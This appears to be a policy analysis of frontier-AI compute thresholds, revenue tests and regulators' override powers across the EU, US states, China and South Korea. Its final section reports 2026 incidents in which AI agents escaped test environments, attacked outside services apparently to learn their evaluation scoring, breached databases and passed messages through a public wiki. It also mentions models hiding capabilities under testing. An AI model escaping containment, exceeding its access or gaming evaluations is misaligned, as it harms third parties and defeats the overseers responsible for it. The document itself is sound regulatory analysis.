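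In California, the Department of Technology makes recommendations, but only a new statute can change the threshold. A Californian statute normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, so a recommendation made by the first deadline, 1 January 2027, would probably not take effect before January 2028. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed faster changes. According to LegiPlex, it would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year.

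New York also sets its thresholds by statute, and its new office cannot change them by rule. But the office could probably decide how to count computation toward the 10^26 threshold. For example, the act does not specify whether to include the computation another model uses to generate training data. A rule that included it could push some models over the threshold.

China uses the pass marks in its national standard instead of a compute threshold, and standards bodies can revise them without a vote in the legislature. The current standard replaced its predecessor after 21 months. Regulators can also widen coverage by interpreting "public opinion attributes" more broadly.

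South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the government change the compute threshold without the National Assembly's approval. Article 32 requires developers to manage the risks of systems whose training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree, currently 10^26 operations.

| Place | Where the number stands | Who can change it | Who can block the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
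| EU | AI Act, Article 51 | Commission | Parliament or Council |
| California | Statute | Legislature, with yearly advice | Governor, by veto |
| New York | Statute | Legislature; the office can clarify the counting | Governor, by veto |
| China | Recommended standard (pass marks only) | Standards bodies | No outside body |
| South Korea | Presidential decree | Government | National Assembly, only by changing the law |

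### California's criteria and its first report

The Department of Technology has to advise on three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the five things it must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
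- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
- how simple it is to determine who is covered
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer

The last three factors favour a number like training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance and an outsider can check. None of the five concerns how well a definition identifies dangerous models. The department must also consider scientific evidence, but its goal is a definition that covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

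In the findings at the start of SB 53, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It left that problem to "additional legislation". If the department concluded that such models had become dangerous, it could tell the Legislature, but section 22757.14 directs it to keep the definitions aimed at those at the frontier.

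The California Department of Technology has until 1 January to submit its first report, which does not appear to be public yet. The department collected comments through an online form until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August.

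### How many models the thresholds cover

By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably used at least 10^25 operations, and it could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 had a numerical estimate above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one.

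Developers seldom publish their compute figures, so many of these estimates are inferred from a model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 could easily be below the EU threshold.

The number of covered models should rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first known model above 10^26, Grok-3, to February 2025. It projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures exclude new versions of a model made without a new main training run. Erben and colleagues made a similar projection for 10^25, with a range of 25 to 2,007 models for the year to August 2026.

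One proposal is for the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 and concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because the AI Office can examine only a limited number. But Epoch AI's median projection is that about 30 notable models will be above 10^26 by January 2027, so the EU would have to keep raising the threshold to cover only 10 to 20.

The pressure to do so is weaker in California because officials there receive a published summary that they have no duty to assess, while each extra covered model gives the EU's AI Office another Model Report to read.

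### Capable models below the thresholds

Compute has tended to track general capability among models built at about the same time, but comparisons across years are much less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so the EU would presume that it poses systemic risk. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which is far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek reports that the model R1 builds on uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that later training used about 20% of R1's compute. R1's total is therefore about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold.

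Much of R1's improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that succeed. All three laws count this compute, but a developer may not need much of it. Erben and colleagues note that training after the main run can greatly improve particular skills with modest compute, and that compute does not reliably predict performance on an individual task. That is a problem for a threshold meant to identify dangerous models, because the danger often lies in one skill, such as finding software flaws. The maker of Model C, the earlier example at 8 × 10^24 operations, could use a fifth more compute to train it on hacking exercises, and the total of 9.6 × 10^24 would still be under the EU threshold.

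Developers can also use compute when someone runs the model. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and an agent may work for hours. Model B, with 400 billion parameters, needs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 8 × 10^14 operations and a task of 10 million tokens takes 8 × 10^18. The longer run may solve problems that the shorter one cannot, but Model B's training compute is 3.6 × 10^25 operations in both cases.

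Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. The student gains some of the larger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Suppose Model A's maker trains a student with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission's counting rules exclude the computation used to train Model A but include the computation it uses to write the student's training text. If Model A writes a tenth of the text, that adds 2 × 10^24 operations and the student stays below the EU threshold. If it writes all of the text, the total is about 2.2 × 10^25 and the student is covered. Neither state law covers the student in either case, so the maker could release it without the transparency report that a frontier model needs. New York's rule on distilled models would have closed this gap, but the March 2026 amendments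 dropped it.

These examples concern capability, and a model that beats GPT-4 at mathematics is not necessarily dangerous. The strongest hacking results so far came from OpenAI's newest models, which presumably used a lot of compute, although OpenAI has not published the figures. A compute threshold is probably still a good way to identify the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, but it is much worse for identifying developers that reach it later with less compute.

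Erben and colleagues ask whether the EU wants early notice of what is coming or coverage of every model at a given level of capability. The two aims call for opposite changes to the threshold. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year and the threshold stayed at a tenth of it, the threshold would also rise fourfold a year, even if better methods halved the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill every year.

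| Year | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run | Compute needed for the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| After one year | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After two years | 1.6 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 |

At first, the threshold covers any model with the skill. Two years later, a developer could build such a model with one thirty-second of the threshold compute. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations would cover that model, but also many older, mostly harmless ones. Erben and colleagues would therefore lower it only as a last resort and deal with dangerous models below the threshold by other means.

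### Other measures of risk

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on general-purpose models in October 2025 (European Commission, 2025), and several look beyond compute. One proposes a model's "reach", the number of people who use it, as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Reach makes sense for harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation. It is a poor guide to the risk from weapons, since one user might be enough to cause harm. Nobody can measure reach before a model is released, either.

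*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) considers safety tests instead. Tests measure danger more directly, but a developer cannot run them before training the model, and a model may not show its full capabilities if it detects that it is being tested. On California's criteria, tests and reach both do worse than compute. Both are more useful for deciding what to do about a model than for deciding, before training, whether its developer has to report.

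Governments could also set different compute thresholds for different kinds of model. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a much smaller specialised model might help design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California and New York use the 10^26 threshold and have no lower one for biological models.

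### What the revenue test leaves out

Frontier developers in California and New York must write a framework only if they meet the $500 million revenue test. Legislators raised California's figure from $100 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and a revenue test spares firms that could not afford a compliance department. But a model's abilities depend on spending, and investors can pay for a very large training run before the company sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on a federal bill, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory worth $32 billion whose website has about 320 words.

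If a laboratory like that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and used it only for its own research, California would apply the lighter duties of any frontier developer, such as reporting critical safety incidents. The laboratory would not have to produce a framework or summaries of risk from internal use. The test also uses sales from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales passed $500 million in March 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

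The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would count spending as well as revenue. It defines "large" developers as those that, over the past three years, have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million, with both figures checked every month. This would cover many well-funded start-ups, but a laboratory with no sales would still be exempt, however much it spent. The start-up version of Model A's maker, which spent $270 million on training, would also be exempt unless its other AI costs came to at least $730 million. A test that covered any firm with either high revenue or high spending would close both gaps.

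### Certainty against accuracy

The best argument for setting the threshold in a statute is that everyone can plan around it. A large training run takes two to six months, and a developer that started one below the threshold would have reason to complain if officials lowered it midway. A fixed number also gives companies less reason to lobby the regulator, and it keeps elected legislators accountable for how much the law covers.

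The number is also fairly easy to check, unlike a claim that a model is "among the most advanced". For Meta's Llama 3.1, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the one-line formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. They suggest that regulators ask for two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data, and investigate if the two differ by more than a factor of ten.

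A threshold that officials never revise gives developers certainty, but it ends up covering the wrong models. Erben and colleagues weigh three ways of keeping it current. The first is a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then update automatically, but the leading developers could move it for everybody else by choosing what to disclose. If one announced a run of 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and a rival's model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would no longer be covered. The second is to hold reviews at fixed dates, which is more predictable, though developers can time their training around them. The third, which Erben and colleagues lean towards, is continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. They would also have regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, so that developers get some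 warning.

The EU's procedure comes closest to this advice, because officials who follow the technology propose the change and elected politicians can stop it. The Commission can also make up for a mistake. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, Model B would lose its presumption of systemic risk, but the Commission could still designate it individually. California has no such power, so an error there lasts until the Legislature passes another bill. If the Department of Technology could adjust the number within limits, after several months' notice and subject to the Legislature's objection, developers would lose little certainty.

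The Commission has the power to revise the threshold, but a year after receiving advice in 2025 to raise it to 10^26, it had not done so. It may have had good reason to wait, since a low threshold gives the AI Office more information while it is still learning. But the Commission has not published a timetable for reviewing the threshold, so developers can neither rely on it staying the same nor predict when it will change.

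### Congress and the state thresholds

Congress could override California's and New York's choices by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. It had not done so by early December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal move towards preemption since that order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right that a president's order cannot repeal a state statute, but an agency can sometimes displace state law if Congress has given it the authority.

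In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

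The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees that day and had gone no further as of September. That month, some House Democrats were asking the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks the change of control could bring a federal standard.

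The bill would keep the threshold of 10^26 operations and let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision and give 180 days' notice of a change. Developers outside the law would know that no official could bring them under it by lowering a threshold. But if models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became capable of something dangerous, only Congress could lower the compute threshold to cover them.

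The states would have little room to fill that gap. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. It names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. The word "new" might allow developers' existing duties to continue, though that would be odd for a clause aimed at those three laws. Courts would probably have to settle the point.

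A federal definition would influence California even if Congress left the state's law in place. Section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

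## Can a regulator overrule a developer in time?

A power to overrule a developer helps only if the regulator can use it before harm happens. China reviews a chatbot before release, the EU can act against a model once it is on the market, and California mostly waits until a developer has broken a rule or hurt someone. The most serious incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models, a stage that none of these approaches covers well.

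### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, the company has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), put the number of attacking agents at about 700 and found that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

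Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. One of its models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during the company's tests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

More cases became public in the autumn. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in a private lawsuit, lists an attempt to hack a university's digital library, access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

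Some of these incidents happened before the July attack, but outsiders learned of them months later. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May, and researchers made this public on 11 September, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). An OpenAI agent entered the Australian database in June, and the government learned of it in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

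A regulator that had promptly received reports of the May and June incidents might have asked about OpenAI's test environments before July. But SB 53 probably didn't require those reports, because it covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission could not enforce that duty until August.

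### The EU asks questions

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August, shortly after the attack. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained that Europe had met the attack with silence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told EU officials about their incidents by then or soon afterwards.

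The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen later said they covered security, external evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. More than 30 developers received requests, according to Cornelißen, although some of the questions concerned copyright and transparency.

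Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen adds that the requests went mainly to firms without such contacts, and that the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Both had received requests by October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office had judged the documents they handed over voluntarily to be insufficient. The simplest explanation is that the office tried informal talks with both companies before sending them formal requests.

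Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the matter as an investigation of both companies. That may be an overstatement, since the Commission can request information without suspecting a breach.

The Commission's language was firmer than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. A few days earlier the Commission had confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which the company's agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

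The European Commission says the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts warned that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

By early December, more than four months after an attack that lasted less than three days, the Commission had not announced any finding against either company or any order to change anything.

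### Does the AI Act cover a model that nobody has released?

The European Commission may lack the power to do more. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that developing and testing a model are "very clearly" outside the EU AI Act.

The Act strongly supports this view. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service. In the Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, Zhang Ying (2026) reads the definitions together and concludes that they leave a structural gap. The Act's drafters had finished products in mind, not the unfinished models that caused the trouble.

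Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes the other side and argues that companies can't assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. Several provisions help this argument:

- Article 55(1)(b) requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its release or use.
- Article 52(1) can require a developer to notify the Commission of a model before its training has finished.
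- Recital 97 exempts purely internal use of a developer's own model, but only if the use is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights.

The recital could matter a lot for models that help build their successors. If a developer uses an internal model to write most of a model it sells, the internal model is arguably essential to the product. But a recital only helps interpret the law, and a court would be unlikely to let it override Article 2(8).

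The Commission appears to rely on a different argument. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory explains why someone should regulate such an escape, but it doesn't fit the Act's wording well. Under Article 3, a developer places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face.

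Article 2(8)'s exception for "testing in real world conditions" probably doesn't help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition.

The Commission has a better case if a model already on sale took part, because tests of a model after its release do not come "before" it goes on the market. According to OpenAI's technical report, as Andrš quotes it, an "internal-only research model" had the "broadest confirmed role", which implies that other models had smaller ones. The Commission could also ask whether a developer with such poor containment is meeting its duties for the models it sells. For the internal research model itself, Scannell's reading is probably right, though only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

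Even if the Commission's view of its powers prevailed completely, it could act only after a model had escaped and done something in the EU. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this applies to a model still in testing only if the Act covers such models. The strongest measures in Article 93 are also poorly suited to this situation, because the Commission can't withdraw a model from the market if the model never entered it. It would have to demand better safeguards instead.

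### California goes to court

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, moved faster towards a binding order, but not under the state's frontier AI law. He had opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack by early September. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

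Bonta found the answers inadequate. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) calls this an accusation of obstruction. According to the complaint, OpenAI did tell the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

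Bonta sued on 16 November. The complaint's caption lists two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning a condition that harms or endangers many people. The state asks for an order to end the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief.

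SB 53 is not on that list. It could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful practice, but the state did not need SB 53 to bring the case.

California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and for this reason considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control, when it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, and that the company broke its own internal policies.

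That last allegation sounds like a violation of SB 53, which penalises a large developer for departing from its published framework. If the framework includes those policies, the Attorney General could probably seek up to $1 million for each violation. If he relied instead on SB 53's ban on misleading statements, he would have to link the case to catastrophic risk. The attack hurt nobody, as far as is known, and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but a court might accept that it revealed a risk of something worse.

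The main reason to use the older laws is probably that a court could order OpenAI to make its testing safer, whereas SB 53 allows a fine but no such order. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control once, the total would be $200,000, less than one maximum penalty under SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, but an injunction would affect OpenAI's conduct far more than either sum.

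SB 53 covers internal models, which the EU's Act may not. Developers send the state summaries of the risks from these models, so officials can learn of dangerous testing, but the law gives them no way to stop it.

A judge could in effect overrule OpenAI by issuing an injunction that requires it to improve its test environments, keep people watching them, or suspend the riskiest tests until it has done so. That decision would come from a court rather than a regulator, and only after the court had heard evidence of harm that had already occurred. The case could also take a long time. Several California counties and cities sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000 and settled in 2019. A preliminary injunction can come within weeks or months, but the state would first have to persuade a judge that it is likely to win.

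OpenAI can argue that public nuisance law deals with lasting conditions, not with an attack that ended in July, and that the company has since changed its monitoring. But the state's complaint describes later discoveries of similar attacks and a continuing threat from the company's tests. What the court orders, if anything, may therefore depend on how much OpenAI's new safeguards have changed since the summer.

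Bonta also had a binding agreement with OpenAI, signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement binds only OpenAI, so it would not help if another developer's agents escaped.

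Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want the court to halt further development. Bonta's narrower case has a better chance. Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property, which is hard for a campaign group, and a judge would hesitate to freeze a whole industry.

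### The Commerce Department removes two models

The US government made the quickest override of 2026 without using any of the frontier AI laws. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's June executive order on AI disclaims any licensing requirement.

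Export controls were made for weapons and sensitive technology. They let the department require a licence before a company transfers something abroad or, in many cases, to a foreign citizen inside the United States. A company that can't separate its foreign users from the others may have to switch a model off for everyone.

The speed comes partly from weak procedural limits. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the ordinary federal rules on public notice and court review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A developer facing the European Commission has much stronger rights to be heard and to sue.

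The episode shows that a government with the legal power and the will can remove a leading model within days. It doesn't show that the decision was right, because a restoration after 19 days could mean either that Anthropic had fixed a real problem or that there had been little to fix. The businesses that relied on the models bore part of the cost either way. Cornelißen cites the June block in advising European software teams to build products that can switch to another model.

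Export controls would also have been hard to use against the July attack, because the internal research model was not on sale and a company that lets only its American staff use a model may not be exporting anything.

The governments therefore differ in when they can first step in.

| | During internal testing | At release | After harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Disputed; the Commission says it won't enforce at this stage | Receives a report but does not approve the model | Can require safeguards or withdrawal |
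| California | Receives summaries; no power to stop a test | Developer publishes a report | Penalties under SB 53; court orders under other laws |
| New York, from January 2027 | Receives summaries; no power to stop a test | Developer publishes a report | Penalties; perhaps court orders under other laws |
| China | Interim Measures do not apply | Officials must approve a public service | Can order corrections or suspend the service |
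| US export controls | Only if the testing involves an export | Can block the model | Can block the model |

### Who has the staff to judge a model?

To decide early, a regulator needs staff who can tell whether a test result indicates danger. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has a little over one person for each of the 30 or so developers that received requests in August, and one evaluation of a leading model could occupy several people for weeks.

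The office can draw on the expertise of outside evaluators and the scientific panel, and it now also has a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and began testing both. The office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers, which may be the easiest way to learn about a test that has gone wrong.

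The American states have much less technical expertise. SB 53 gave California no team of model evaluators. The Attorney General's office is strongest in litigation, and its complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. They can prove that OpenAI made a misleading statement without being able to test a model, but they would need outside experts to explain to a judge how to secure a test environment. New York's office has barely begun to hire.

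China's capacity for judging dangerous capabilities is hard to assess, because the tests its officials are known to run concern content.

The EU has 40 safety specialists, but even a larger staff could not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI itself did not know about it. Johnson reports that evaluators from METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions telling the models how to behave. A regulator would have to judge whether those monitors work and receive their alerts quickly. Otherwise it will learn from the victim that a model has escaped, as OpenAI did.

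### The case for prior approval and its costs

The July attack is a strong argument for some kind of advance review, because it ended before any authority could have read an incident report, let alone drafted an order. Hugging Face and OpenAI worked together to repair the damage, but if a model helped someone release a pathogen, or its weights spread across the internet, no later decision could undo the harm. When review comes only afterward, the public bears the risk while officials gather evidence.

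But approval before release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was testing the models and had not asked to release them. China's system has the same limit, since it does not cover internal models. To prevent this kind of incident, a regulator would have to review something before testing starts.

Requiring approval for each model would also cause delay. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a two-month review of the first, the average for a filing in Beijing, would have ended shortly before the second was ready. The delay would cost money and also harm safety, because the models that help attackers find software flaws also help the people who repair them.

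Officials would miss some dangerous models and wrongly flag some safe ones. Suppose a regulator reviews 30 models a year, 3 of them dangerous, and its tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones. On average, it would miss 0.6 dangerous models a year and wrongly flag 2.7 safe ones.

- Dangerous models held back: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4
- Safe models held back: 0.1 × 27 = 2.7
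- Dangerous models approved: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6

Slightly more than half of the models the regulator held back would be safe, and it would approve a dangerous one about every 20 months. Such an approval could be worse than having no review if customers took it as a guarantee. These rates are invented, but whenever few models are dangerous, even a fairly good test produces many false alarms. Whether review is worthwhile despite these errors depends on how much harm the 2.4 dangerous models the regulator stopped would have done.

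Political misuse is harder to quantify. An official who can delay a company's main product can ask for favours unrelated to safety, and the company may grant them to avoid the delay. Clear criteria, a deadline, published reasons and a quick court appeal reduce this danger. The Commission's procedures provide some of these protections, but export controls provide very few. The June episode is therefore a better argument for writing a proper override into law than for relying on the Commerce Department's export controls.

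A regulator could take a narrower approach and approve the place where a developer tests its most dangerous models instead of each model. American laboratories already have to register and pass an inspection before they can hold certain pathogens, but most of their experiments need no separate approval. An AI regulator could likewise check that a developer's test environment is isolated, that people respond to alerts and that somebody can shut the test down. One inspection would cover many models, so this approach would delay releases much less.

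A small office could also handle the inspections. If five people spent two weeks a year inspecting each of 15 developers, the total would be 150 person-weeks, or the work of three to four full-time staff. Inspectors would miss some flaws, as OpenAI's own engineers did, and developers change their systems often. Approval would therefore have to require developers to report every escape within a day or two, even if nobody was hurt.

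None of the four laws gives a regulator the power to overrule a developer in time. The Commission could argue that Article 55 already requires secure testing, but it would first have to win the dispute over the research exemption. California and New York would need new legislation, and China would have to extend its rules to models that the public never sees.
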